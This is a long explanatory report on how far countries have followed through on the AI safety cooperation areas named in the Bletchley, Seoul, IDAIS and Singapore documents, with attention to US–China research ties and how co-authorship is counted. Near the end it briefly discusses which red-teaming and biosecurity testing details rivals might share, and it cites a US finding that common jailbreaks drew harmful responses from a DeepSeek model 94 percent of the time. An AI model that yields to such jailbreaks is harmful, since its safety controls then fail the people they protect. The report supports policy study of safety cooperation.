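# Follow-through on AI safety cooperation areas named in international consensus documents

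## The lists, and what counts as follow-through

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways their developers didn't intend. Most of the worry concerns frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose systems. A model released in one country can do damage in any other, and since 2023 governments and scientists have repeatedly drawn up lists of safety problems that countries should tackle together. Ministers signed some of these lists, while others came from meetings of scientists who spoke only for themselves.

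A *cooperation area* is a subject on one of these lists, such as tests for dangerous abilities or a common way to report accidents. *Follow-through* is joint work in that area by people or organizations from more than one country after the list appeared. People disagree about how much follow-through there has been, partly over facts and partly because they count different things. Some accept a joint communiqué as progress, while others want to see two laboratories run the same test.

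### The documents in order of date

The first government list is the Bletchley Declaration. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to it at the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. New Zealand joined in October 2024. Most of the text is about principles, with only a short part on joint work. The signatories undertook to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to build "respective risk-based policies" at home, collaborating "as appropriate". Evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing fall under those national policies, so the governments came closer to agreeing to develop their own tests than to develop tests together. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier safety, and noted that cooperation on common principles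 and codes of conduct might be relevant.

A smaller group, without China, met on the summit's second day. The AI Safety Summit's *Safety Testing* (2023) is a chair's statement on behalf of ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States), the EU and ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

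Just before the summit, scientists had published their own list through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a Track II dialogue in which scientists, scholars and former officials meet without speaking for their governments. They asked governments to track AI incidents and to define "red lines" that would force a system's shutdown. This first statement is included in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from CHAI, a Berkeley research group that helped to organise the meeting. In Beijing the following March, participants proposed five red lines, including ones on self-replication and cyberattacks, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In Venice that September, they added emergency planning, early-warning thresholds and research on verification, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as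 a Global Public Good* (2024). At a fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, participants called for red lines whose observance others can check, according to *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024. On the 21st, leaders agreed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The parties were the same ten countries and the EU that had formed the testing group at Bletchley. One paragraph holds their cooperation areas:

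- sharing information about what models can do and where they fail;
- monitoring harms and safety incidents;
- exchanging or jointly creating evaluations and data sets;
- setting up shared technical resources;
- promoting research security.

They also wanted an international network to advance the science. Its natural members were the AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

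A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, again without China, agreed to the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to share best practices and evaluation datasets and to work together on guidelines for safety testing. They also aimed to have proposals on risk thresholds, the points beyond which a model's dangers would be severe without safeguards, ready for the next summit, which France held in February 2025. This is the only cooperation area in the Bletchley and Seoul texts that has a target date.

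The next document, the research paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), examines which subjects suit states that distrust each other, a question the summits had left vague. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues judged verification mechanisms and protocols less risky for rivals to work on than shared infrastructure and evaluations. The paper's 22 authors, led from Oxford, hold posts at universities and institutes in Britain, the United States, Canada and France, and none lists a Chinese institution.

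Chinese institutions took part in the Singapore Consensus, which grew out of a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities for assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Two of the eight planning committee members came from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and several governments' safety institutes.

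The document is mostly a survey of technical problems, but it borrows from Bucknall and colleagues the idea of "areas of mutual interest", where a developer loses little by sharing. The analogy is to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but still exchange information on aviation safety. The first example of such an area is risk thresholds. Some tests for dangerous abilities also qualify, although Song and colleagues warn that methods for eliciting more dangerous behaviour from a model could be too sensitive to share.

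A second conference, held in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries, led to a revised edition that July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The new edition covers society's ability to withstand AI failures in more depth. It also identifies a handful of directions that matter for every kind of risk, including agreed thresholds, secure infrastructure for outside testing, shared incident reporting, and hardware that would let a company or a state prove it is keeping a commitment.

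### Six areas that keep coming back

The lists use different terms, but six subjects recur, four of which are described here. *Evaluations* are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The "red lines" of the IDAIS scientists are a strict version of the *risk thresholds* explained above. *Incident reporting* covers agreed ways to record serious events and tell others about them. *Shared practices* loosely covers codes of conduct, safety frameworks and standards.

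A *verification mechanism* is a technical way for one party to check another's claim about its AI systems without seeing its secrets. An evaluator tries to find out something new about a model, such as what data its developers trained it on, while a verifier tries to confirm or refute a specific claim, such as that the developers used a particular dataset. *Secure testing infrastructure* lets outsiders examine a model without being able to steal it. Both Singapore editions describe an ideal version in which the examiner cannot access the model's internal parameters and the developer cannot learn exactly which tests the examiner ran.

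| Area | Bletchley 2023 | IDAIS 2023–25 | Seoul 2024 (both texts) | Bucknall and colleagues 2025 | Singapore 2025 | Singapore 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Yes, mainly within national policies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk thresholds | No | Yes | Yes (ministers) | Yes, under protocols | Yes | Yes |
| Verification mechanisms | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reporting | No | Yes | Yes (leaders) | Yes, under protocols | In part: incident response | Yes |
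| Secure testing infrastructure | No | In part: secure checks of test results | In part: "shared technical resources" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared practices | In part: codes of conduct | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gap between experts and governments is widest on verification. The Venice scientists, the Oxford-led analysts and both groups in Singapore all wanted work on it, but neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul signatories mentioned it. China has also agreed to less than the table might suggest. It signed only the Bletchley Declaration, so evaluations and codes of conduct are the only areas here that the American and Chinese governments accepted in the same text, both in hedged language.

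The agreement among the expert lists is weaker evidence of consensus than it looks, because many of the same people worked on them. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, convened the first IDAIS meeting, co-wrote the Bucknall paper and sat on the committees for both Singapore editions. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua was a convener of IDAIS and also sat on both committees. Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on both the Bucknall paper and the Singapore documents. The appearance of incident reporting in a fourth expert list may therefore reflect wide agreement or a small community repeating itself, and it is hard to tell which from the lists alone.

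### Promises, research agendas and proposals

These documents are of three kinds, and only the first commits anyone to act.

The Bletchley and Seoul texts are political promises by governments, with no penalty for inaction and wording that is soft even for such promises. The leaders in Seoul introduced their cooperation areas with the phrase "These steps may include", so a government that has done nothing about incident monitoring since 2024 has not broken its word. Officials used stronger language when they described these texts to the press. One UK Government release said the Seoul agreement "committed nations to work together to launch an international network", but the agreement expresses a "shared ambition to develop" one. Another, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, says nations committed to collaborate on testing guidelines, but the ministers had written that they "plan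 to". Readers who judge governments by the press releases will therefore find more broken promises than those who judge them by the texts.

The Singapore Consensus is a research agenda whose contributors took part in their individual capacities. It describes itself as "not a policy document", though one chapter sorts the research by policy field. It can steer the contributors' own laboratories and perhaps some funders, but it cannot bind the ministries and companies that employ many of them. The IDAIS statements also come from scientists, but much of their content is demands on other people. The first two, for instance, ask AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budget on safety. If companies ignore that request, the appeal has failed, but no one has broken a commitment.

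The proposal from Bucknall and colleagues is the work of analysts, and its scope is narrow. They compared areas by how much risk cooperation would carry, left the benefits for later work, and did not claim to have found the best areas. A low risk rating means that rivals could work on a subject fairly safely, but it is not a forecast that they will or a reason for them to start.

### Grades of follow-through

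Joint work can be as slight as a repeated phrase or as solid as a routine that two governments both rely on. Five grades keep these apart:

1. Restatement: a later document lists the area again.
2. Meeting: people from several countries come together to work on it.
3. Joint text: they publish a statement, a report or guidelines under common names.
4. Joint research: they publish work with data or methods of their own, such as a test they ran together.
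5. Shared procedure: two or more parties use the same test, reporting format or alert line in their normal business.

The first grade, restating an area, is a baseline that requires no joint work. It is on the scale only because people so often cite it as evidence of momentum.

The top two grades are rarer, but arms control has examples of both. The Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods of nuclear verification during the Cold War, reached grade four. Bucknall and colleagues credit it with helping later arms agreements. The Open Skies Treaty reached grade five. Its members flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, and the flights became routine. The aircraft used only certified sensors with a resolution fixed in advance, so each side knew what the other could see, and the country below had the right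 to inspect the aircraft before takeoff.

Separating grade three from grade four takes some judgement. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks that Bengio chairs, began with an interim edition in May 2024. Thirty countries contributed to that edition, including the United States and China. The report is serious joint work, but it belongs in grade three because its contributors survey existing research. The Singapore Consensus belongs there too, which means a document can list areas for future cooperation and also count as follow-through on an earlier list. If every new list counted as progress on the last one, the record would improve each year without anyone running an experiment. A joint text therefore deserves weight mainly where it contains something its predecessors lacked, such as an agreed definition or a number.

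Bucknall and colleagues make a coarser but roughly similar distinction. They use "coordination" for parties that acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals in parallel, as in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, and "collaboration" for parties that pursue a goal jointly, as in a joint research and testing exercise by the British and American institutes. Grades four and five are collaboration in this sense. The lower three are mostly coordination, although a long report with many authors arguably counts as collaboration.

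The scale relies on public information, and governments have reasons to keep some of the most useful contacts quiet, so an empty record is weaker evidence of inactivity in a sensitive area than in an open one. The grades also measure how far joint work has gone, not how much good it has done. Without the fifth grade's requirement that the parties use a reporting format, one that nobody fills in would outrank a report that changed several governments' minds.

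### Allies and rivals

A joint test by British and American officials and a joint test by American and Chinese officials would both be grade four, although they would be evidence of very different things.

The summits divided countries this way from the start. Every country at Bletchley, including China, agreed to the general declaration, and then a group without China took up model testing. The Seoul Statement of Intent six months later had the same members as that group. So when institutes in those countries share a test, they are carrying out an arrangement among states that mostly cooperated closely on security before frontier AI became a concern. Their work may be valuable, but it does not show that the broader consensus at Bletchley affected rivals. A single total for "international cooperation" would hide this, because it could rise every year while Washington and Beijing had no contact.

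The obstacles also differ. Showing an ally how a country tests for bioweapon skills poses a modest security problem. The same exchange with a rival might reveal secrets, help a competitor advance faster or enable sabotage, the dangers that Bucknall and colleagues examine. Rivals still cooperate when they see a clear interest in doing so. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. The exchange was technically small but mattered a good deal between two nuclear adversaries, and a modest US–Chinese result on AI should get similar credit.

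China's absence from the Seoul texts is also poor evidence that it rejects the areas in them. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, the organisers released a Global AI Governance Action Plan that proposed shared platforms for mutually recognised safety testing, a global framework for sharing information on threats, and exchanges of best practice. These proposals overlap heavily with what the ministers had agreed in Seoul. Concordia AI cautioned that the plan was issued in the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and that no public body was responsible for carrying it out. Even so, China and the countries behind the Seoul texts seem to want some of the same things and to lack a shared forum for pursuing them.

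Whether the people involved are officials or private researchers also matters. Academic contact between the United States and China is extensive, but the two governments have much less contact on AI. Contributors to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, for example, include staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and of the EU's AI Office, along with two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under China's industry ministry. Many Americans from companies, universities and non-profits also contributed, but nobody from a US federal agency did. The document is therefore evidence that people in rival states work together, but it provides very little evidence about whether their governments do.

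The split into allies and rivals leaves out some countries. Brazil signed the Bletchley declaration but neither of the Seoul texts considered here, while India and Kenya signed the Seoul ministers' text but not the leaders' text. None of the three is a strategic competitor of the United States in AI in the way China is, but they are not quite allies either. Singapore is a full member of the testing group and hosts the conferences where Chinese and Western scientists write joint documents.

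### Attribution

If joint work appears in an area a year after a list names it, the list may have caused the work, or the work might have happened without it.

It is easy to credit the lists with co-authorship that might have happened anyway. According to figures from Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers in 2017, six years before the Bletchley Declaration, and has kept that place. A 2025 paper on evaluations by authors in Beijing and California is follow-through by definition, since it comes after the list, but similar papers were appearing before any list existed. Crediting the lists would require evidence of a change, such as more of these papers than the earlier trend would predict or a shift towards the listed subjects.

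The way people write the lists makes the problem worse. Bucknall and colleagues chose their four areas partly because cooperation on them was already emerging, citing joint tests that government institutes had run before the paper came out. This is a sensible way to find realistic areas, but it also means that further joint tests after April 2025 were likely whether or not anyone read the paper. An author could produce an impressive record of follow-through by listing only work already under way.

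A list can also influence work that doesn't cite it, so missing citations are weak evidence that it had no influence. Bengio and colleagues hope their agenda will inform research funding. An official who reads it and funds a project on secure testing has no reason to cite it, and the researchers who receive the money may never learn where the idea came from.

The Network is one of the better examples of follow-through that outsiders can trace to a statement. In May 2024, when no such network existed, the leaders in Seoul wrote that they wanted an international network to advance AI safety science. In November 2024 a group of AI safety institutes founded one, which since December 2025 has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. But Britain had launched its institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments had set up similar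 bodies before the Seoul meeting. These agencies had the same new job and the backing of friendly governments, so they would probably have started working together eventually. The statement may have mostly affected how soon they did so and which of them took part.

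## Four views of what the lists have achieved

People who know the same record, including the Network's work, disagree about what the lists have achieved. Some point to research cooperation that survived a bad political period, and others to the many promises that were easy to make. A third view is that joint output was never the purpose of the lists, and a fourth is that some joint work would be a mistake. Several people hold two of these views. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped plan both Singapore meetings, treats the Singapore Consensus as evidence of real agreement and has been scathing about the pledges governments made at the Paris summit.

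### Research cooperation outlived the freeze

The American and Chinese governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The newsletter aisafetychina describes the next two years as a freeze on direct engagement over AI safety (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). The two governments agreed to set up a new dialogue when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026.

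Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, argues in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) that observers of this period have conflated policy cooperation with research cooperation. Governments engage in *policy cooperation* when they coordinate their regulation, standards or enforcement, and Li agrees that this collapsed. Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI safety in January 2025, and weeks later the United States refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI Action Summit. That September, Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Li thinks that *research cooperation*, in which institutions in several countries jointly produce technical knowledge, shared vocabulary and risk assessments,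 grew over the same months. Examples include the IDAIS meetings, the Singapore Consensus, and a glossary of AI terms with parallel American and Chinese definitions, which came from a dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University.

Li's explanation starts by comparing the AI meetings with US–Chinese climate work, which depended on sponsorship by national leaders and shrank when Trump withdrew it in his first term. Private foundations pay for the AI meetings and universities or independent organisations host them, so there was less for a hostile administration to cancel. Li also gives three reasons specific to AI. A dangerous system built in San Francisco can harm people in Shanghai, so each side can use findings about risk even if the two governments never coordinate. No mature international body assesses AI risks as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate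 Change assesses warming, so the researchers are filling a gap. Former staff and affiliates of a few institutions, especially Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, now work at think tanks, companies and government bodies on both sides, so their contacts would survive the closure of any one channel.

The organisers of the Singapore meetings make a similar argument. Tegmark said that the Paris summit had left a false impression of disagreement about safety (Davies, 2025, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*). He said companies can share their safety concerns without giving away commercial secrets, and rival governments don't want disasters in each other's countries. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who sat on both planning committees, called the document a promising sign in a time of geopolitical fragmentation. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development,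 had opened the conference by hoping for "a launchpad for further technical collaboration" (Teo, 2025, *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*). Daniel Castro goes further in an op-ed that the Washington think tank ITIF summarises. He thinks the two countries could share research, incident reports and adversarial tests without aligning their laws.

However, Li's examples are mostly meetings and joint texts, which are in the middle of the scale of follow-through. Some of them also did not result from the lists. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, for example, began in October 2019, four years before Bletchley. Li could therefore be right that research ties are resilient even if the lists did nothing to make them so.

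Li also concedes that the research seldom reaches policymakers. In Washington, the people who attend unofficial dialogues with Chinese scholars are mostly not the people who brief Congress on AI strategy. There is no procedure for passing the glossary's definitions to NIST, the American standards agency. Chinese institutions are closer to their government, which gives them influence but leaves Western partners unsure whether their Chinese co-authors are free to disagree with official policy. Li proposes appointing liaisons between the dialogues and standards bodies, recruiting more dialogue participants into government, and briefing officials regularly.

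Li saw no bilateral framework for AI cooperation and thought that none might come under Trump. That expectation has already failed. By late September 2026 the US and Chinese governments had set up a dialogue channel and planned a further exchange for November, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). This could count in Li's favour, since Li mainly hoped that research ties would be ready for use once politics changed. But Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that concern rose in both countries after Anthropic released its Mythos model in April, with cyberattack abilities beyond anything seen before. That concern is a more obvious trigger for the dialogue, and might have led officials to talk without any groundwork by researchers.

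### The lists are mostly rhetoric

Critics have argued for as long as the lists have existed that signing a declaration is easy for a government, so a signature is weak evidence of what it will do next. They expect governments to put competition first whenever a declaration gets in the way. In November 2023 The Next Web reported predictions that the Bletchley Declaration would have no real impact, along with complaints that large technology companies had shaped it.

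The criticism grew after the Paris summit in February 2025. Parmy Olson wrote in a Deccan Herald column that the final statement would do almost nothing to make AI safer, and that it focused more on economic opportunity than on measures from the earlier summits. The charge is serious because the ministers in Seoul had chosen the Paris summit as their deadline for proposals on risk thresholds. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a leaked version of the text as "bereft of firm commitments and concrete actions". Tegmark told Olson that the governments should have turned the voluntary promises of Bletchley and Seoul into requirements for companies to test new systems before release and share the results.

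A year later, at the summit in New Delhi, the United States signed the main declaration. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, took this as a bad sign, calling the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" in an AFP report carried by Free Malaysia Today (2026). She reasoned that if a government that had refused to sign in Paris was now willing to, the text must suit the industry and threaten nobody. Kak may well be right about New Delhi, but her argument is hard to test. No summit could count as a success if an American refusal shows that cooperation has failed and an American signature shows that the text is empty, so a declaration's wording is better evidence than its number of signatories.

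Other sceptics are more open to the possibility that the summits matter. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) leaves open whether the New Delhi texts will influence the UN's new dialogue on AI governance or become "largely ceremonial footnotes". Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) credits every summit since Bletchley with some progress, but argues that non-binding principles look less significant each year because the technology and the political tensions are both growing faster than the agreements.

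Sceptics give two explanations for why statements by the United States and China lead to so little action. One is the countries' interests. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that both have also embraced AI as a means of global competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult. Trump also stressed competition the same month, telling reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins".

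Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* puts more of the blame on weak and divided bureaucracies. If no agency can evaluate models, define thresholds, reconcile economic with security concerns and authorise the next step, an endorsement by two presidents creates "a channel rather than a process". American agencies have the added problem of new leadership with each administration. Weak bureaucracies would still be easier to fix than rivalry over AI, since governments can build up an agency in a few years but are unlikely to stop competing.

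Sceptics can point to many past talks that achieved little. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that earlier efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or fell apart over unrelated disputes. Dylan Welch, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, says recent US–Chinese engagement has produced little except frustration. Neither opposes talks, though. Kimmel wrote about how to make an AI dialogue work, and Welch thinks talks now could prepare for more serious coordination later.

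Much of the harshest criticism also concerns the Paris and New Delhi declarations, which covered far more than safety and said little about technical work. It does not automatically apply to a research agenda like the Singapore Consensus or to the allies' work on model testing. A critic who dismisses those as empty rhetoric would have to show that the work they called for did not happen.

### Joint output is the wrong measure

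A list could also succeed without leading to any joint papers. Bengio and colleagues want the 2026 Singapore Consensus to guide research funding, show where more openness from companies would help researchers, encourage competitors to share information, and support policy frameworks. Most of this could happen within individual countries. Song and colleagues had an even more modest goal for the first edition, hoping mainly for better conversations between scientists and policymakers.

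In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which helped to run both conferences, describe two practical uses for the consensus document. Governments in Southeast Asia can use it as a research roadmap, so that they don't each have to work out where to start, and as a common language for coordinating research and regulation. If a ministry in Jakarta borrowed its categories for a national funding programme, it would be using the document as the officials intended, but a count of international co-authorship would not include this.

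Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, makes a broader argument for judging cooperation this way. He calls his approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026). Because nobody yet knows how to keep increasingly powerful systems safe, he thinks each country getting better at building AI safely matters far more than the two agreeing to do the same things. The most important decisions will be domestic, and each government will make them out of self-interest. Contact is useful because each side can learn methods from the other. American researchers have more experience with frontier safety, while Chinese regulators have four years of practice in registering and testing models.

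Contact also helps each government see what the other is doing. Without that knowledge, Sheehan argues, leaders will assume that their rival has abandoned safety to win. He doesn't expect American officials to believe a Chinese assurance that Beijing takes some risk seriously, but a long technical conversation usually shows whether the other side has thought hard about a problem and worked on it. He describes the result as confidence in the other side's understanding rather than its intentions, and he regards binding agreements as a bonus.

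Other supporters of talks apply a similar standard. Before the Beijing summit, MacCarthy and Schonander's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026) recommended that the two governments aim for a common understanding and leave specific outcomes for later. Singer (2026), also of Carnegie, wrote that the United States and China would need to build the foundation for a global conversation. Singer convenes unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts, and so has both first-hand knowledge and a stake in the idea that dialogue is worthwhile.

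Singer also offers a historical case in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a Foreign Affairs essay written with Christina Knight (Knight and Singer, 2026). He Jiankui, a scientist in China, revealed in 2018 that twins had been born whose genes he had edited in secret. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and the Chinese government, which had at first praised it, punished him. International bodies then encouraged China to raise its ethical standards. China outlawed unauthorised editing of heritable genes, required central approval for research on human gene editing and created a national ethics committee. At least on paper, many of its rules now resemble those in Europe and North America. A shared view of the danger helped to change national law without the need for a joint experiment.

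The case is a good one, but it has limits as a model for AI lists, because a scandal came first and may have moved Beijing more than any outside advice did. Knight and Singer also don't think a shared understanding is enough for AI. They want the two countries to jointly develop good practice for testing models and building safeguards. Singapore's organisers still aim for joint work too. The Singapore Conference on AI included international research collaboration among the purposes of its first edition, and when Teo opened the 2026 conference, she hoped that shared projects would "move us from dialogue to action" (Teo, 2026, *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*).

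The view that a list should be judged by the groundwork it lays can be tested only if its defenders specify the effect they expect. Otherwise, they can always say that it's too early to tell. If the list is meant to guide funding, some grants should be traceable to it. Teo mentioned offers of funding for projects that the Consensus had prioritised, but didn't name the funders or the amounts. If the purpose is a common vocabulary, standards bodies should start to use the terms, though Li's complaint about the glossary suggests that this does not happen by itself.

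### Some gaps are prudent

Sheehan thinks that in some areas, learning how to test for a capability is close to learning how to build it. To find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, for example, evaluators must get it to perform as well as it can, and their notes on what worked would be useful to anyone who wanted to make one. Where rivals have done nothing together, officials on both sides may therefore have sensibly chosen not to cooperate.

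Many people who make this argument also favour talks, and the useful part of their work is where they draw the boundary. Knight and Singer would have the United States and China discuss how to look for risks, but not exactly how they look or what they find:

| Subject | Suitable to discuss with a rival | Better kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attempts to break a model's safety controls) | How to set up the experiments and extend them to more threats | The specific tactics that work |
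| Laboratory studies of whether AI helps people make dangerous substances | Laboratory security, and harmless experiments that can stand in for dangerous ones | How experts get the model to help, and the biological or chemical knowledge involved |
| Safeguards | Content filters, limits on what a system may execute, usage restrictions | Anything that requires access to the model's inner workings |

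Under these rules the two countries could talk productively about test design for years without ever running the same test on the same model. Their record would stay in the lower grades of follow-through by design. The people who write the lists accept some version of this limit. Bengio and colleagues, for example, make an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

Sheehan suggests weighing a technique's effect on safety against its effect on capability. If it would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he would want even an adversary to have it. These figures are illustrative, and no one can measure safety or capability precisely enough to apply such a rule mechanically. Where technical exchange looks too risky, he proposes that the two sides instead discuss their general approaches to testing.

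Secrets can also leak through talk alone. Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, supports dialogue on national security grounds. At an event that Chow covered, she argued that talks show Washington where Chinese AI is heading and what has gone wrong there, and that without them the United States would struggle to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her argument may persuade Americans who are suspicious of talks, but it would give a Chinese official who read it a good reason to say very little. Beijing is already suspicious, and Kimmel notes that Chinese state media have accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

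An American laboratory that keeps a good safeguard to itself may protect a commercial or strategic lead, but it may also leave Americans exposed to systems with weaker safeguards built elsewhere. Knight and Singer cite US government research in which common jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safety controls, drew harmful responses from a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American models. Anyone can download the DeepSeek model, including people who want to attack the United States.

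A government that doesn't want to make the effort can also use prudence as an excuse. That excuse is believable only if someone can say what a rival would have learned from the work. Bucknall and colleagues rated verification mechanisms less risky for rivals than shared evaluations or infrastructure, which allows a rough check. If caution explains the gaps, rivals should have cooperated more on verification than on the other two. If they have done nothing on verification either, the likelier reasons are cost, immature technology or lack of interest.

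### Where the views part

The commentators disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Li and the sceptics agree that policy cooperation between Washington and Beijing broke down, and Sheehan doubts that binding agreements with real force are currently possible. They disagree on four questions.

1. **Did rivals do the work, or only allies?** Tests among allies would neither help Li's case nor embarrass Kreps, since both are talking about the United States and China.

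2. **Does the work go beyond texts?** People who mainly want a shared vocabulary can be content with a glossary, but Kak would not be. Joint research or a shared procedure would be much harder to dismiss as rhetoric.

3. **Did the lists cause it?** This matters most to anyone deciding whether to pay for another list. The answer could also differ from one kind of effect to another, since a document might change what a funder supports and have no influence on who works with whom.

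4. **Are the missing areas the important ones?** Researchers and officials may have done the easy items and left the rest, so the number of areas with some activity is a poor guide. For each empty area, it matters how much harm joint work could have prevented and how much a rival could have learned from it.

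## Have researchers in rival states written safety papers together?

Researchers in rival states have written safety papers together, and the co-authorship figures from Bucknall and colleagues show that they were doing so well before anyone drew up a list of cooperation areas. It is harder to tell whether the joint papers cover subjects on the lists, and whether the lists led to more of them. Most of the evidence comes from counting papers, and the totals depend a good deal on how the counter defines a joint paper and a safety paper.

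### How to count a joint paper

Counts of cross-border papers usually rely on the institutions that authors list. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project, uses this method in its dataset *Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics*. A paper by researchers at New York University and Oxford counts once, as a collaboration between the United States and Britain. If someone at Peking University joins them, the paper counts three times, once for each pair of countries. Adding a second American university doesn't change the count.

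Under this rule, a paper with forty American authors and one Chinese author counts as much as one that two laboratories planned and ran together. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, uses a different rule, giving a US–Chinese link less weight when institutions in other countries also took part. A text like the Singapore Consensus, with contributors from 11 countries, would count in full under the first rule and for much less under the second.

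Affiliation also differs from nationality. A Chinese doctoral student at Stanford counts as American, so a paper she writes with her American supervisor is not a joint paper, but later papers they write together are joint if she has taken a job at Tsinghua. A spokesperson for NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, said in WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* that such partnerships often last long after the student has left. Many researchers have also changed where they work. The share of top AI researchers based in China rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent, according to a Carnegie China study covered in The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The number of joint papers could therefore rise because researchers in existing partnerships moved to China.

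Company laboratories cause a similar problem. In 2015, a team at Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in Beijing, introduced deep residual networks, an important advance in machine learning. A database might record that team as Chinese, American or both.

### How to count a safety paper

AI safety research has no standard definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory wrote its own very broad definition, covering safety, security and related concerns, and trained a machine-learning model to find articles that fit. The Observatory acknowledges in *Still a drop in the bucket* that the model sometimes selects articles that don't belong, so the totals are estimates.

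Much of the research counted as AI safety probably has little to do with the concerns behind the consensus documents' lists of cooperation areas. Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts and household appliances, is among the ten companies with the most safety articles between 2019 and 2024, according to a table from the Emerging Technology Observatory. A paper on how well a car's camera works in fog would be useful safety research, but it wouldn't help with risk thresholds or incident reporting for frontier models.

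The model also works only on articles with English titles and abstracts. It probably misses a smaller share of joint papers than of Chinese papers overall, since American and Chinese researchers who write together mostly do so in English. This makes joint papers look like a larger part of China's safety research than they are.

China ranks first among American partners in safety research as the Observatory defines it, but fourth in a set of 692 papers on bias in AI systems, a subject that some people include in safety and others treat separately. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), who examined these papers in *Whose fairness?*, found 29 by American and British institutions together, 17 by American and Canadian ones, 14 by American and German ones and 13 by American and Chinese ones. One likely reason for China's lower rank is that Chinese institutions contribute little to general research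 on fairness (1.5 percent of the total), although they account for 19.1 percent of the work on bias in language models.

### What the safety figures show

A figure in the paper by Bucknall and colleagues shows the percentage of American AI safety papers with co-authors from each partner country, by year. The data come from the Observatory's Country Activity Tracker, an online tool for comparing countries' AI research. A paper with both Chinese and British co-authors counts towards both countries, so adding up the percentages would overstate how many papers had any foreign co-author. China was the most common foreign partner, but a clear majority of American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

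The figure also leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data for those years were incomplete. It therefore ends before the Bletchley summit and can't show what happened after the lists were published, though it is good evidence of what was happening without them.

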